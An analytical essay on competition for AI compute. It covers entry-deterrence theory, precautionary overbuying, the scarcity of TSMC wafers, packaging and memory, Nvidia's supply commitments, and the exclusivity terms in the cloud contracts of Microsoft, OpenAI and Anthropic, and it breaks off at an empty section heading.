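Krishna (1993), in *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations*, showed that the usual argument for lasting monopoly breaks down when many units of capacity become available one after another. Deterring entry at one stage changes the cost of deterring it later, sometimes so much that the incumbent deters entry only at the final stage. The outcome depends on when capacity arrives, how large the early units are compared with the later ones, how heavily the firms discount the future, and how long the buying stage lasts compared with the life of the industry. In AI the buying stage shows no sign of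 ending, which is bad for an incumbent hoping to buy every unit, although a single very large early block would help it.

Firms that start out equal can also end up with very different amounts of capacity. In *Auctions with endogenous valuations* (Krishna 1999), two equal bidders compete for units sold in sequence, and one ends up with all of them if final payoffs are convex, meaning that each extra unit adds more profit than the one before. Increasing returns to scale in production are not enough to produce this result. So the greater efficiency of large training clusters doesn't by itself imply that one lab will buy all the compute, because a tenth cluster would also have to be worth more to its owner than the ninth.

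Pre-emption is harder when there are several entrants, because each can sponsor a new data centre, leaving the incumbent with more blocks to buy. Developers may also start building in the hope that the incumbent will buy them out. Having several incumbents weakens pre-emption too. Suppose two established labs earn 45 each, and a third lab's entry would leave all three with 25. Keeping it out is worth 20 to each incumbent, or 40 to the two together. The entrant will pay up to 25, so neither incumbent will outbid it alone, and each would prefer the other to pay. An agreement to share the cost would solve their problem but would probably attract antitrust scrutiny.

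### Uncertain demand and ageing chips

Firms build or reserve capacity before they know how much they will need. Maskin (1999), in *Uncertainty and entry deterrence*, found that this uncertainty makes deterring entry more expensive and therefore rarer. If demand turns out low after a rival enters, the incumbent leaves some of its capacity idle, so the price falls less than it would rise if demand were high. On average this benefits the entrant, so the incumbent has to build more capacity to offset the benefit.

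Uncertain demand can make it much less profitable to keep a rival out. In a scaled-up version of Maskin's numerical example, the price is 3 minus a hundredth of total output, each unit of capacity costs 1 to build and 1 to run, and the smallest viable entrant has 20 units. When demand is certain, the incumbent can keep the entrant out with 80 units and earn 16, compared with 12.5 if it lets the entrant in. If the price at any given output is equally likely to be 0.67 higher or lower than expected, the incumbent needs about 103 units to keep the entrant out, and its expected profit from doing so drops to about 3. It therefore lets the entrant in, which still earns it 12.5.

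Idle capacity can deter entry when demand grows fast. In *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity* (Robles 2001), the entrant is willing to lose money in a first period to gain a foothold in a larger market in the second. To keep it out, the incumbent must hold enough capacity to make entry unprofitable over the two periods together, which may be more than the incumbent can use at first. DuPont was accused of using a titanium dioxide plant to deter rivals in this way. Robles proves the result for rapid growth, which with linear demand means that the highest price any customer would pay rises by more than half between the periods. Demand for AI may well be growing that fast, so a lab's idle compute could deter an entrant.

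But compute becomes less useful as it ages, and Robles notes that only the capacity left after depreciation has value as a commitment. If a lab needs 80 units to deter a rival that will decide in two years, and its chips lose 20% of their usefulness each year, it has to buy 125 units now. The rival can meanwhile wait for the next generation of chips. Holt and Scheffman call this the entrant's advantage of flexibility, because the entrant can "decide everything from scratch" while the incumbent is stuck with what it bought.

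Evidence from older industries is mixed. Robles lists three studies that found firms using idle capacity to prevent entry and two that found otherwise.

### Overbuying

A lab that overbuys compute to drive up the price does not need to buy the specific capacity a rival depends on, but it also pays the higher price.

Suppose lab A needs 100 units of compute, at a price of 1 each, to serve its customers. It buys another 20 and leaves them idle, which pushes up the market price. Each unit of service takes one unit of compute, and A's rivals pass their whole extra cost on to customers, so A can raise its own price by the same amount without losing sales. Whether this pays depends on how much the price of compute rises and whether A had already fixed the price of its first 100 units.

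| Price of compute rises to | A's extra revenue | A's extra cost if 100 units have a fixed price | A's extra cost if none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| 1.4 | 40 | 28 | 68 |

Overbuying pays in only one of the four cases, when supply is so tight that 20 units move the price by 40% and A has a contract that shields it. Holt and Scheffman's general rule is that the price a firm can charge must rise by more than its average cost. In the profitable case, A's price rises by 0.4 and its average cost by 0.28. A must also keep buying for as long as it wants the effect to last, and the high price gives suppliers a reason to expand.

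A lab can run experiments on spare chips, whereas a sawmill that overbids for logs, as Weyerhaeuser's rivals accused it of doing, may have little use for the extra ones. If those experiments are worth 0.7 per unit to A, the net cost of the 20 units falls by 14. With a fixed-price contract, overbuying then pays even when the price rises only to 1.2.

But A's main rivals probably have long-term contracts too, so a higher market price mostly hurts young labs that haven't signed yet, and their costs barely affect what A can charge. Overbuying therefore looks more useful for slowing newcomers than for profiting at the expense of established competitors.

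### Ordering too much out of caution

Labs can contract for more compute than they expect to need without intending to hurt a rival. Suppose a lab's need next year is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150 units. It can contract now at 1 a unit, and it wastes that money on any unit it doesn't need. If it runs short and can't buy more, it loses a profit of 4 on each missing unit. The lab should keep adding units until the expected gain from the last one equals the expected waste. That happens at 130 units, 30 more than its average need, where the last unit has a 20% chance of gaining 4 and an 80% chance of wasting 1.

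If the lab expects to be able to buy more later at 1.5 a unit, running short costs it only an extra 0.5 a unit, and it should contract for just 83 units. The size of its order therefore depends heavily on what it expects other buyers to do. Suppose four such labs face suppliers with 400 units in total. If all four expect to be able to buy more later, they contract for about 332 units and leave about 68 for later sale. If all four fear a shortage, they try to contract for 520, which leaves nothing to buy later and creates the shortage they feared. A newcomer then can't buy any capacity, even if the four labs never colluded to exclude it.

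The way suppliers share out scarce goods can make this worse. Suppose a supplier has 100 units, four labs need 30 each, and the supplier divides its stock in proportion to orders. If every lab orders what it needs, each gets 25. If one lab orders 39 instead, it gets about 30 and the others get about 23, which gives them a reason to exaggerate too. If all four order 60, each is back to 25, but the supplier now sees demand for 240 units when the real need is 120. It may build far too much, or it may distrust its orders and build too little. Memory makers face this judgement in the current shortage. Deposits and take-or-pay terms discourage exaggeration, because a lab that inflates its order might have to pay for units it doesn't need.

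How a lab uses its surplus compute gives some indication of why it bought it. A lab that bought extra as a precaution should be willing to rent it to a rival once it knows its own needs, whereas a lab that bought it to keep it from rivals would refuse even a good price. SpaceXAI's leases to Anthropic suggest that it has chips to spare. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since a lab that turns a rival away may simply expect to need the chips next quarter.

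## Chip fabrication, packaging and memory

Chip designers hold most of the reservations at the factories, so a shortage there usually affects labs indirectly. The value of an early reservation depends on which step of production is scarce. An AI chip needs a processor die, high-bandwidth memory and a slot on a packaging line, and whichever is in shortest supply limits the number of finished chips. A designer with enough dies for 90 chips, packaging for 100 and memory for 80 can ship 80. Losing a tenth of its packaging to a rival would not change that, but losing a tenth of its memory would reduce shipments to 72.

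### How the bottleneck moved

In 2025, packaging and memory seem to have been the scarce steps. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply that year. They used only about 12% of the advanced processor dies, meaning those from the 3- to 5-nanometre generations of chipmaking. (A smaller number means a newer generation.)

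Epoch inferred each company's chip sales from its revenue, then used the chips' specifications to work out how many wafers, packaging slots and memory stacks they required. It compared these requirements with supply a few months earlier, because a factory makes the die about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. The estimates rely on guesses about prices and production yields. They also lack data on chips that Google and Amazon hold in stock, which probably makes those companies' shares look too small. These errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 12% and 90%.

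AI chip designers would take most CoWoS and HBM even in a glut, because AI chips are the main use for both, so a high share doesn't prove scarcity. The shares are more useful for showing where extra supply could come from. In 2025, a designer that wanted more dies could try to outbid a phone maker, but one that wanted more packaging had almost nobody outside AI to outbid, so it had to take slots from another AI chip designer or wait for TSMC to expand.

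TSMC expanded CoWoS capacity quickly. The estimates Epoch relied on put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. A company that had reserved every line at the end of 2023 would have held only about a fifth of the capacity two years later.

By 2026 the dies themselves were scarce. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, named TSMC's 3-nanometre lines as one of the biggest constraints on AI. Phone and PC makers had been the main users of those lines, but AMD and Google had started using them for AI chips by 2025, and Nvidia, Amazon and Meta were following. In SemiAnalysis's model, AI takes just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures aren't comparable with Epoch's 12%, which also covers older 5-nanometre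 lines and counts only AI processors, while SemiAnalysis includes the networking chips and ordinary processors in the same servers.

If the forecast is right, phones and PCs will keep only 14% of 3-nanometre output in 2027, down from about 40%, partly because phone makers are moving to the newer 2-nanometre generation. In 2026, an AI chip designer can still get wafers that would otherwise go to phone makers. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the phone makers' 3-nanometre wafers for the year would be enough for about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin processors, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUs, if the memory and packaging were available. By 2027 phone makers will have far fewer of these wafers to lose, so an AI chip designer that wants more is more likely to have to take them from another.

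New production lines will not relieve the shortage soon, because TSMC must first build more cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where the machines stand. SemiAnalysis expected cleanroom space to fall short of demand for two years from March 2026. TSMC's investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022.

SemiAnalysis thought packaging was "tight but easing" by then. Chip designers could send some of the work to outside firms such as Amkor and SPIL, or use a competing method from Intel, as Google and Amazon had begun to do. But in September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's CoWoS packaging was still in short supply, along with its 3nm and 2nm wafers. The two accounts are compatible because TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of wafers it can make and has no reason to build much more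 than that.

### How TSMC divides its capacity

TSMC does not publish its rules for allocating scarce wafers, so most of the evidence comes from analysts and unnamed people in the supply chain. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" and think it prioritizes AI over consumer electronics. AI processors bring in more revenue per chip because they are large and need complex packaging. They also account for most of TSMC's growth, while phone sales are flat by comparison.

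AI customers can also show TSMC several years of expected demand because labs have signed long contracts for compute. A lab's take-or-pay contract with a cloud provider may therefore help the provider's chip supplier get wafers, even though the lab never deals with TSMC.

Nvidia and Apple get the most advanced capacity, according to Chen's supply-chain sources, but they have not secured all of it. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, obtained more 3-nanometre capacity in 2026 after it sent more AI chip designs for manufacture. TSMC would gain little from letting Nvidia become its only large AI customer, since Nvidia could then bargain much harder over price.

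For now TSMC has more bargaining power than its customers. Chen (2026) wrote in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that supply-chain sources heard TSMC assert that power more openly than before on its October earnings call. The company was then on course to grow revenue by 44% for the year. Customers who can't get enough wafers may turn to Samsung, which has won orders for some of Tesla's chips and a place in Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, or to Intel. SemiAnalysis considers both clearly behind TSMC in technology, so switching would reduce performance as well as take time.

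### Reports of credit limits

In mid-November 2026, reports appeared that TSMC had begun to ration capacity partly by creditworthiness. Eastmoney's *什么信号？台积电调整产能分配机制 客户财务健康度成硬指标* (2026) relayed a story from Taiwan's Commercial Times, which cited industry insiders. By this account, TSMC sets each customer's credit limit based on its balance sheet, past losses, product competitiveness and business outlook. A customer that orders more than its limit must put up cash for the excess, and some customers must prepay to hold capacity. TSMC also checks the progress of data-centre projects, because it worries about AI companies financing one another's purchases.

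TSMC has not confirmed this. *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged* (Faisal, 2026) noted that the company had announced no new policy and quoted Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice president, as saying that customers had not changed their orders. Other outlets repeated the story but also relied on unnamed industry sources, so their coverage adds little evidence.

The prepayments are plausible, since Nvidia has told investors that it pays deposits and premiums to secure supply. A formal credit limit would be newer, but it would fit a market in which TSMC has more orders than it can fill and can choose the safest customers. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that Taiwanese chip designers had begun receiving notices of higher foundry prices for early 2027, which also suggests that buyers have little power to refuse terms.

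If the reports are true, the limits would favour the richest customers. Suppose two designers each want $15 billion of wafers but have a limit of $10 billion, so each needs $5 billion in cash. Nvidia, which held $56.6 billion in cash and securities in July 2026, could pay easily, but a young chip company might have to cut its order by a third. Faisal expected the burden to fall hardest on makers of custom AI chips, several of which raise money through convertible bonds. Nvidia would then gain an advantage over smaller rivals without paying anyone to exclude them.

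Nvidia says many of the AI clouds and model makers it serves are "growing faster than their balance sheets" can support. If TSMC does check whether data centres are being built on time, financially weak customers could count against Nvidia too.

### What Nvidia has promised its suppliers

Nvidia's supply commitments are the amounts it has agreed to spend on components and manufacturing capacity it has not yet received. They have grown much faster than its sales.

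| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Revenue in the quarter | Commitments divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | 0.9 |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $68.1 billion | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $81.6 billion | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion (press reports) | $115.8 billion | 3.4 |

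The first commitment figure is in a copy of Nvidia's November 2025 filing hosted by Boardroom Alpha, and Fortune (2026) reported the second. The next two come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) and *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (Schilling) both give the latest figure as $390 billion.

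The largest jump came between April and July 2026, when commitments rose by $160 billion, mainly for memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* attributes the entire amount to memory, which goes a little further than Nvidia's own wording. Part of the rise reflects higher prices, so commitments grew faster than the quantity of chips. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices would rise further in 2027, according to Manufacturing Dive. She expected Nvidia's supply to fall short of demand until at least early 2028.

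In July, Nvidia also gave a schedule for the $279 billion. Of this, $92 billion was due by the end of January 2027, $87 billion in the following fiscal year, $88 billion in the year after that and $12 billion later. Almost all of the commitments therefore fall due within about two and a half years, a much shorter period than the 20-year leases on data centres.

These sums are supply commitments, under which Nvidia pays a supplier and gets components. They are separate from Nvidia's guarantees, under which it pays only if a customer fails to pay its landlord or power supplier. In July and August 2026 the guarantees had a maximum of $108.5 billion, with $105 billion for the Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease and $3.5 billion for smaller AI clouds.

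Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* conflates guarantees with supply commitments in its headline. The $530 billion matches the total in Nvidia's August commentary: $279 billion for supply, $108.5 billion of guarantees, and about $143 billion for other items such as cloud services, leases and investments. Only a fifth of the total is guarantees, and only about half is for supplies that rival chip designers also want. The article also reports that supply commitments rose by almost $250 billion in one quarter, but Nvidia's figures show a rise of $160 billion. Shilov's later total of $540 billion likewise combines commitments to customers with the $390 billion for suppliers.

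### Nvidia's share of packaging, and the plants it pays for

Epoch's figure of over 90% of CoWoS is for four companies together. Estimates for Nvidia alone mostly run from about 60% to just over 70%. The higher figure, which Taiwan's Economic Daily News reported in February 2025, covers only that year's capacity for CoWoS-L, the version that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use. The lower figure is Morgan Stanley's mid-2025 forecast of Nvidia's share of all CoWoS wafers in 2026. Much of the range therefore comes from measuring different things. On either estimate, Nvidia takes more than all other designers combined.

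Nvidia has also begun to pay for factories that have not been built yet. In October 2026 it arranged funding for six of its suppliers. In November it announced wider commitments with companies including the packaging firms Amkor and SPIL and the substrate makers Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics. A substrate is the small, dense circuit board that connects a packaged chip to the rest of the computer.

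The Kinsus agreement shows that a chip designer can pay a supplier to add capacity for its exclusive use. Kinsus plans to expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than three and a half times its present level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the full addition should be ready in the third quarter of 2028. Other chip designers keep the supply they have today, but they can't buy from the new lines while those lines are reserved for Nvidia. Whether this harms them depends on whether Kinsus would have built the lines for anyone else and whether other substrate makers can expand as fast.

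### OpenAI's letters to the memory makers

In October 2025, OpenAI sought to secure memory directly from manufacturers, announcing letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix as part of Stargate, its data-centre programme. The letters set a target of up to 900,000 wafers a month of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. HBM is a stacked form of DRAM. The target was about 40% of world DRAM output at the time.

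A letter of intent usually binds neither side. OpenAI and the memory makers published no price, delivery schedule or minimum purchase, so the figure of 900,000 wafers described what OpenAI might want and the suppliers might make.

The target was also far more than one lab could have used at once. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of 2026 DRAM demand, measured in bits. HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per bit, so it would take roughly a quarter of the wafers. OpenAI's target of 40% was well above the HBM needs of all the world's AI chips combined. AI servers also use ordinary DRAM, which narrows the gap, but the target makes more sense as a hope for later years than as an order for 2026.

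Memory prices rose steeply in the months after the announcement. In December 2025, Micron said it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers. By February 2026, SemiAnalysis was calling the memory shortage the worst in four decades.

The letters alone took no wafers off the market, but they may have raised prices by making other buyers fear a shortage. A cloud provider that believed 40% of output would soon be unavailable had good reason to order early and order more than it needed, as the four cautious labs did in the earlier example. OpenAI could have had this effect on its rivals at almost no cost, whether or not it meant to.

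Demand was growing anyway, so it is hard to say how much the letters added. Chiam and colleagues point out that Nvidia's newer chips each carry 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell. Its next server racks hold three times as much ordinary memory per central processor, and many companies are also replacing old servers. Weak phone and PC sales offer little relief, since a 10% fall in consumer shipments would free only about 3% of the world's DRAM.

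It remains unclear how much of OpenAI's target has turned into firm orders. By July 2026 Nvidia had a much firmer claim on future memory, and its accounts set out the amounts and years. Adding OpenAI's target to Nvidia's commitments may count some of the same wafers twice, because OpenAI runs much of its work on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia buys the memory in them.

Memory makers have moved from letters to long contracts. Samsung has reportedly put 60 to 70% of its future memory capacity under five-year agreements. This shifts the whole burden of any shortage onto buyers who haven't signed. Suppose a memory maker can produce 100 units and customers want 110. If everyone shares the shortage, each gets about 91% of what it wants. If customers with contracts take 65 units in full, the others get only 35 of the 45 they want, or about 78%. A lab's supplier that signs late could therefore run short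 of memory even in a mild overall shortage.

Long contracts also make new factories easier to finance. Samsung would be unwise to build at its present pace without them, because memory makers have often built during a boom and then suffered when prices collapsed.

SemiAnalysis found that profit margins on ordinary DRAM had caught up with those on HBM, or even passed them. Buyers who want more HBM will probably have to pay more, because a memory maker can now earn just as much from standard chips. A memory maker would also need little compensation for refusing to sell HBM to one AI chip designer, because it could use the wafers for ordinary DRAM and lose almost nothing. Nvidia's August commentary mentions no promise by any memory maker to refuse such sales.

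### Does Nvidia's buying shut out its rivals?

Tom's Hardware argues that Nvidia's procurement "effectively denies its rivals access to sufficient production capacity" at TSMC and elsewhere. The usual reply is that Nvidia pays for new production facilities and uses the capacity it buys.

Nvidia seems to use the supply it buys. In October 2025 its stock of components and finished goods was worth $19.8 billion, about four months of production at that quarter's costs. By July 2026 the stock had grown to $31.6 billion, but production had grown too, so it was still about four months' worth. If Nvidia were hoarding parts to keep them from competitors, its stock would probably have grown faster than its production.

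The schedule of future deliveries is also consistent with ordinary use. At the July quarter's rate, Nvidia spends about $96 billion a year making what it sells, slightly more than it had committed for either of the next two fiscal years ($87 billion and $88 billion). It could therefore use those deliveries without any growth in sales. The $390 billion reported in November is harder to judge. It equals more than three years of production at the October quarter's rate, and whether Nvidia can use it on time depends on how the deliveries are spread and whether sales keep growing.

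Krattenmaker and Salop's measure of foreclosure leaves out whatever the buyer would have used anyway. If Nvidia uses nearly everything it buys, its rivals are losing scarce parts to a company with more customers. That can hurt them badly, but it is hard to tell apart from normal competition. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs, so a dollar's worth of scarce components supports about four dollars of sales. It would therefore want the parts even if it had no rivals.

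The claim about new plant is only partly right. It is strong for substrates and outsourced packaging, where Nvidia's agreements add lines that suppliers might not have built so soon. It is weak for 3-nanometre wafers, because TSMC can't add enough cleanroom before 2028 whatever Nvidia pays. It is also weak for memory in the short run. Nvidia says it is working with the three big memory makers to increase capacity, but a third of its July commitments fell due within about six months, too soon to build a new factory. Those chips had to come from existing or nearly finished lines, so each wafer Nvidia took was unavailable to other buyers.

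Nvidia's rivals have still been able to grow. Amazon gained 3-nanometre capacity in 2026, and SemiAnalysis expected a huge increase in shipments of Google's TPUs. But Amazon and Google are very large companies that are also Nvidia's customers. Smaller chip designers have a harder time because a lab has to adapt its software to a new chip, and it will hesitate to do so unless it can count on getting thousands more later. If Nvidia holds most of the wafers and memory for the next two years, a newcomer may fail to win the customers that would have justified giving it capacity.

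The evidence so far favours the view that Nvidia buys supply to use it rather than to keep it from rivals. Growing stockpiles, or a supplier's promise not to serve AMD or Google, would weaken that view. If Nvidia's sales fell and its dedicated lines, such as those at Kinsus, stood idle while rivals were still short of substrates, the reservation would only keep rivals out.

Buying on this scale is also a risk for Nvidia, which would owe its suppliers for memory and wafers even if AI companies stopped ordering. Tom's Hardware reported that Jensen Huang had apparently begun to doubt that the strategy could last. Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. *What we know about Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim CEO* (Scribner, 2026) reported on 12 November that Kress had become interim chief executive.

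### Competition inquiries

Competition authorities have looked at Nvidia mainly as a seller of chips. French officials raided its offices in September 2023 as part of an inquiry into graphics cards and cloud computing. In 2024, American newspapers reported that the Department of Justice had taken charge of examining Nvidia. In September of that year, Bloomberg reported that the department had sent the company a subpoena. Nvidia denied receiving one.

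China's market regulator has publicly gone further against Nvidia than any other regulator. In December 2024, it opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had broken the conditions on its purchase of the networking company Mellanox, which included supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law and said it would investigate further. The case is hard to separate from the trade dispute between China and the United States.

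In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia also disclosed that regulators in the European Union, the United States, Britain, China and South Korea had asked about its sales of processors and its "efforts to allocate supply". Those questions concern who gets Nvidia's finished chips. By the end of 2025, none of these authorities had announced a decision on Nvidia's reservations of wafers, packaging or memory. An inquiry into those reservations would need different evidence, especially Nvidia's contracts with TSMC and the memory makers.

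### Which labs gain

When Nvidia reserves capacity, it sells the resulting chips, and any lab not barred by export controls can try to buy or rent them. This helps labs that have no chips of their own. OpenAI benefits most visibly, since it will occupy the Ohio campus that Nvidia is guaranteeing. Anthropic benefits by renting Nvidia processors from SpaceXAI, which benefits as their owner. Nvidia's reservations therefore do more to concentrate chip design than to put any one lab ahead.

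Nvidia still has some influence over which labs grow. It can decide whose orders to fill first, and by July 2026 it had committed $25 billion to investments focused on AI model makers and private companies that finance or build infrastructure. But it has a strong reason to keep several labs in business, because a single surviving lab could demand lower prices or design its own chips.

Google is in a different position because it both designs chips and trains models. When it secures wafers for TPUs, it can use the chips for its Gemini models first and rent out the rest. Its reservations are therefore closer to a lab's, and could contribute directly to a lead. TPUs were in production on TSMC's 3-nanometre lines in 2025, before Nvidia's and Amazon's chips, so Google already had some production there when the shortage began.

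Google also gets more compute for its money. Nvidia charges about $4 for chips that cost $1 to make. For its TPUs, Google pays closer to the production cost, plus a share for Broadcom, which helps design and supply them. Rising component prices could reduce this advantage. If that $1 cost doubled and Nvidia still charged $4, Google's saving would shrink from nearly $3 to nearly $2. Nvidia seems unlikely to absorb that much, and Shilov reports that rising costs have led it to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027.

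Anthropic depends less on any one chip designer than most labs do. It is one of the main outside sources of demand for TPUs, according to SemiAnalysis, and it also rents compute from Amazon, whose Trainium chips compete for the same 3-nanometre wafers. If Nvidia takes wafers from Google, Anthropic loses some TPUs but may be able to rent more Nvidia processors. But Google and Amazon decide how many of their chips Anthropic gets, and Google could use the TPUs it supplies to Anthropic for its own models.

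Labs that rely on a chip designer without secure supply have the most to lose. A lab that plans to run on a start-up's processors, or to introduce its own first chip in 2027, will need wafers and memory when established designers are competing for nearly all of them. It can buy Nvidia's chips instead if it has the money, but it will pay Nvidia's margin, and the new chip may be a generation behind by the time TSMC has the capacity to make it.

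## Computing contracts between AI labs and cloud providers

Chip designers sell much of their output to cloud providers, so most labs can get only as much compute as a cloud has agreed to supply. A lab can promise to use a single cloud, as OpenAI did with Microsoft in 2019, or buy from many, as Anthropic does. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft is the clearest case of exclusivity between a lab and a cloud, because the companies announced the exclusivity in writing and later announced each step they took to end it.

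### What Microsoft and OpenAI agreed

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become "our exclusive cloud provider". OpenAI would move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft (2019) said it would also be OpenAI's preferred partner for bringing new technology to market.

When the companies extended the deal in January 2023, Microsoft (2023) said that Azure would run all of OpenAI's work, including its research, its products and the API that lets other companies' software use its models. Microsoft could sell access to the models through Azure and build them into its own products. OpenAI could not buy compute from another cloud provider without Microsoft's permission.

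Microsoft first loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing in January 2025, when it replaced exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI could then go elsewhere if Microsoft turned an order down. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build more capacity, mainly for research and training. GeekWire reported that OpenAI could now bring Oracle and other partners into Stargate, its $500 billion data-centre programme. Azure remained the only cloud that could offer OpenAI's API, and Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's technology in products such as Copilot.

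In October 2025, Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI could now buy compute from anyone. It could also offer products other than the API on any cloud, and sell API access to American national security customers wherever they ran their systems. For everyone else, the API would stay exclusive to Azure until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence.

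The companies removed that last restriction in April 2026. The new terms let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). New products still launch on Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but its licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, but Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI. The new terms also removed a legal risk to OpenAI's $50 billion deal with Amazon, according to index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal*.

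### Who lost from the exclusivity?

In these announcements, OpenAI made the exclusive promises, first as a buyer of compute and then as a seller of models, but none includes a promise by Microsoft to refuse compute to other labs. The exclusivity directly hurt competing clouds, which could not rent machines to OpenAI or offer its API. Rival labs lost access only to the Azure capacity that OpenAI was using, and in November 2025 Microsoft signed a large contract with one of them, Anthropic.

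The exclusivity could also limit OpenAI's growth, which depended on how fast Microsoft was willing to build. By October 2025, OpenAI had committed to spending $1.4 trillion on infrastructure and hoped eventually to add $1 trillion of capacity a year. That was far more than Microsoft would want on its balance sheet, according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025).

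A right of first refusal can discourage other clouds from bidding, even though it sounds much milder than exclusivity. Suppose a competing cloud offers to fill an OpenAI order at a price of 100 without knowing whether the work will cost 90 or 110. Microsoft can estimate the cost better because it has run OpenAI's systems for years. If the cost is 90, Microsoft matches the offer and keeps the order. If the cost is 110, Microsoft declines to match, and the other cloud wins the order but loses 10 on it. A cloud that foresees this will ask for a higher price or not bid. Microsoft's right did not stop Oracle from winning OpenAI's business, perhaps because OpenAI needed more capacity than Microsoft wanted to supply at any likely price.

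The $250 billion order also gave Microsoft some of the protection from competition that exclusivity had provided. If it is a take-or-pay commitment like Anthropic's, other clouds have little chance of winning that part of OpenAI's business. But the order doesn't restrict OpenAI's other purchases, and OpenAI's plans were several times larger than the order.

### Anthropic's many suppliers

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's processors. Amazon is still Anthropic's "primary cloud provider and training partner", according to a funding announcement published by GIC, an Anthropic investor, but customers can buy Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The table gives Anthropic's largest compute contracts, with figures from Zinner and Sean.

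| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | Serious breach, or for any part Microsoft fails to deliver |
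| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | About $37 billion once fully delivered | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google and others, for more TPU capacity | Estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery | Payment depends on delivery and deployment |

Anthropic's contracts go well beyond these. Its amended prospectus of 2 November 2026 put all its future compute and infrastructure commitments at about $895.4 billion, excluding the TPU estimate in the last row. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, with obligations running as late as 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. That is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter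 rate, but it also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale.

Nearly a quarter of the $895.4 billion in commitments may never fall due. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identifies $213.8 billion that one side can still end, or that depends on a supplier first obtaining finance, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its site. Almost all of this conditional money would fall due after September 2027, so Anthropic's later growth depends partly on whether lenders keep funding smaller cloud providers.

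Anthropic's accounts also show that reserving too little compute is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half its compute bill, and said this cost "significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed this mainly to the short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. A lab with less money would have had to turn customers away or train less.

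Buying from several suppliers gives Anthropic some protection if one of them favours its own models. It also ties up less of any one supplier's capacity than a single contract of the same total size would. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) counted 18 relationships between Anthropic and the companies that supply, host or fund it, including an $11.6 billion commitment to the network company Akamai. Together, these contracts could still leave little capacity for a newcomer, even though none is exclusive.

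### Renting from a rival

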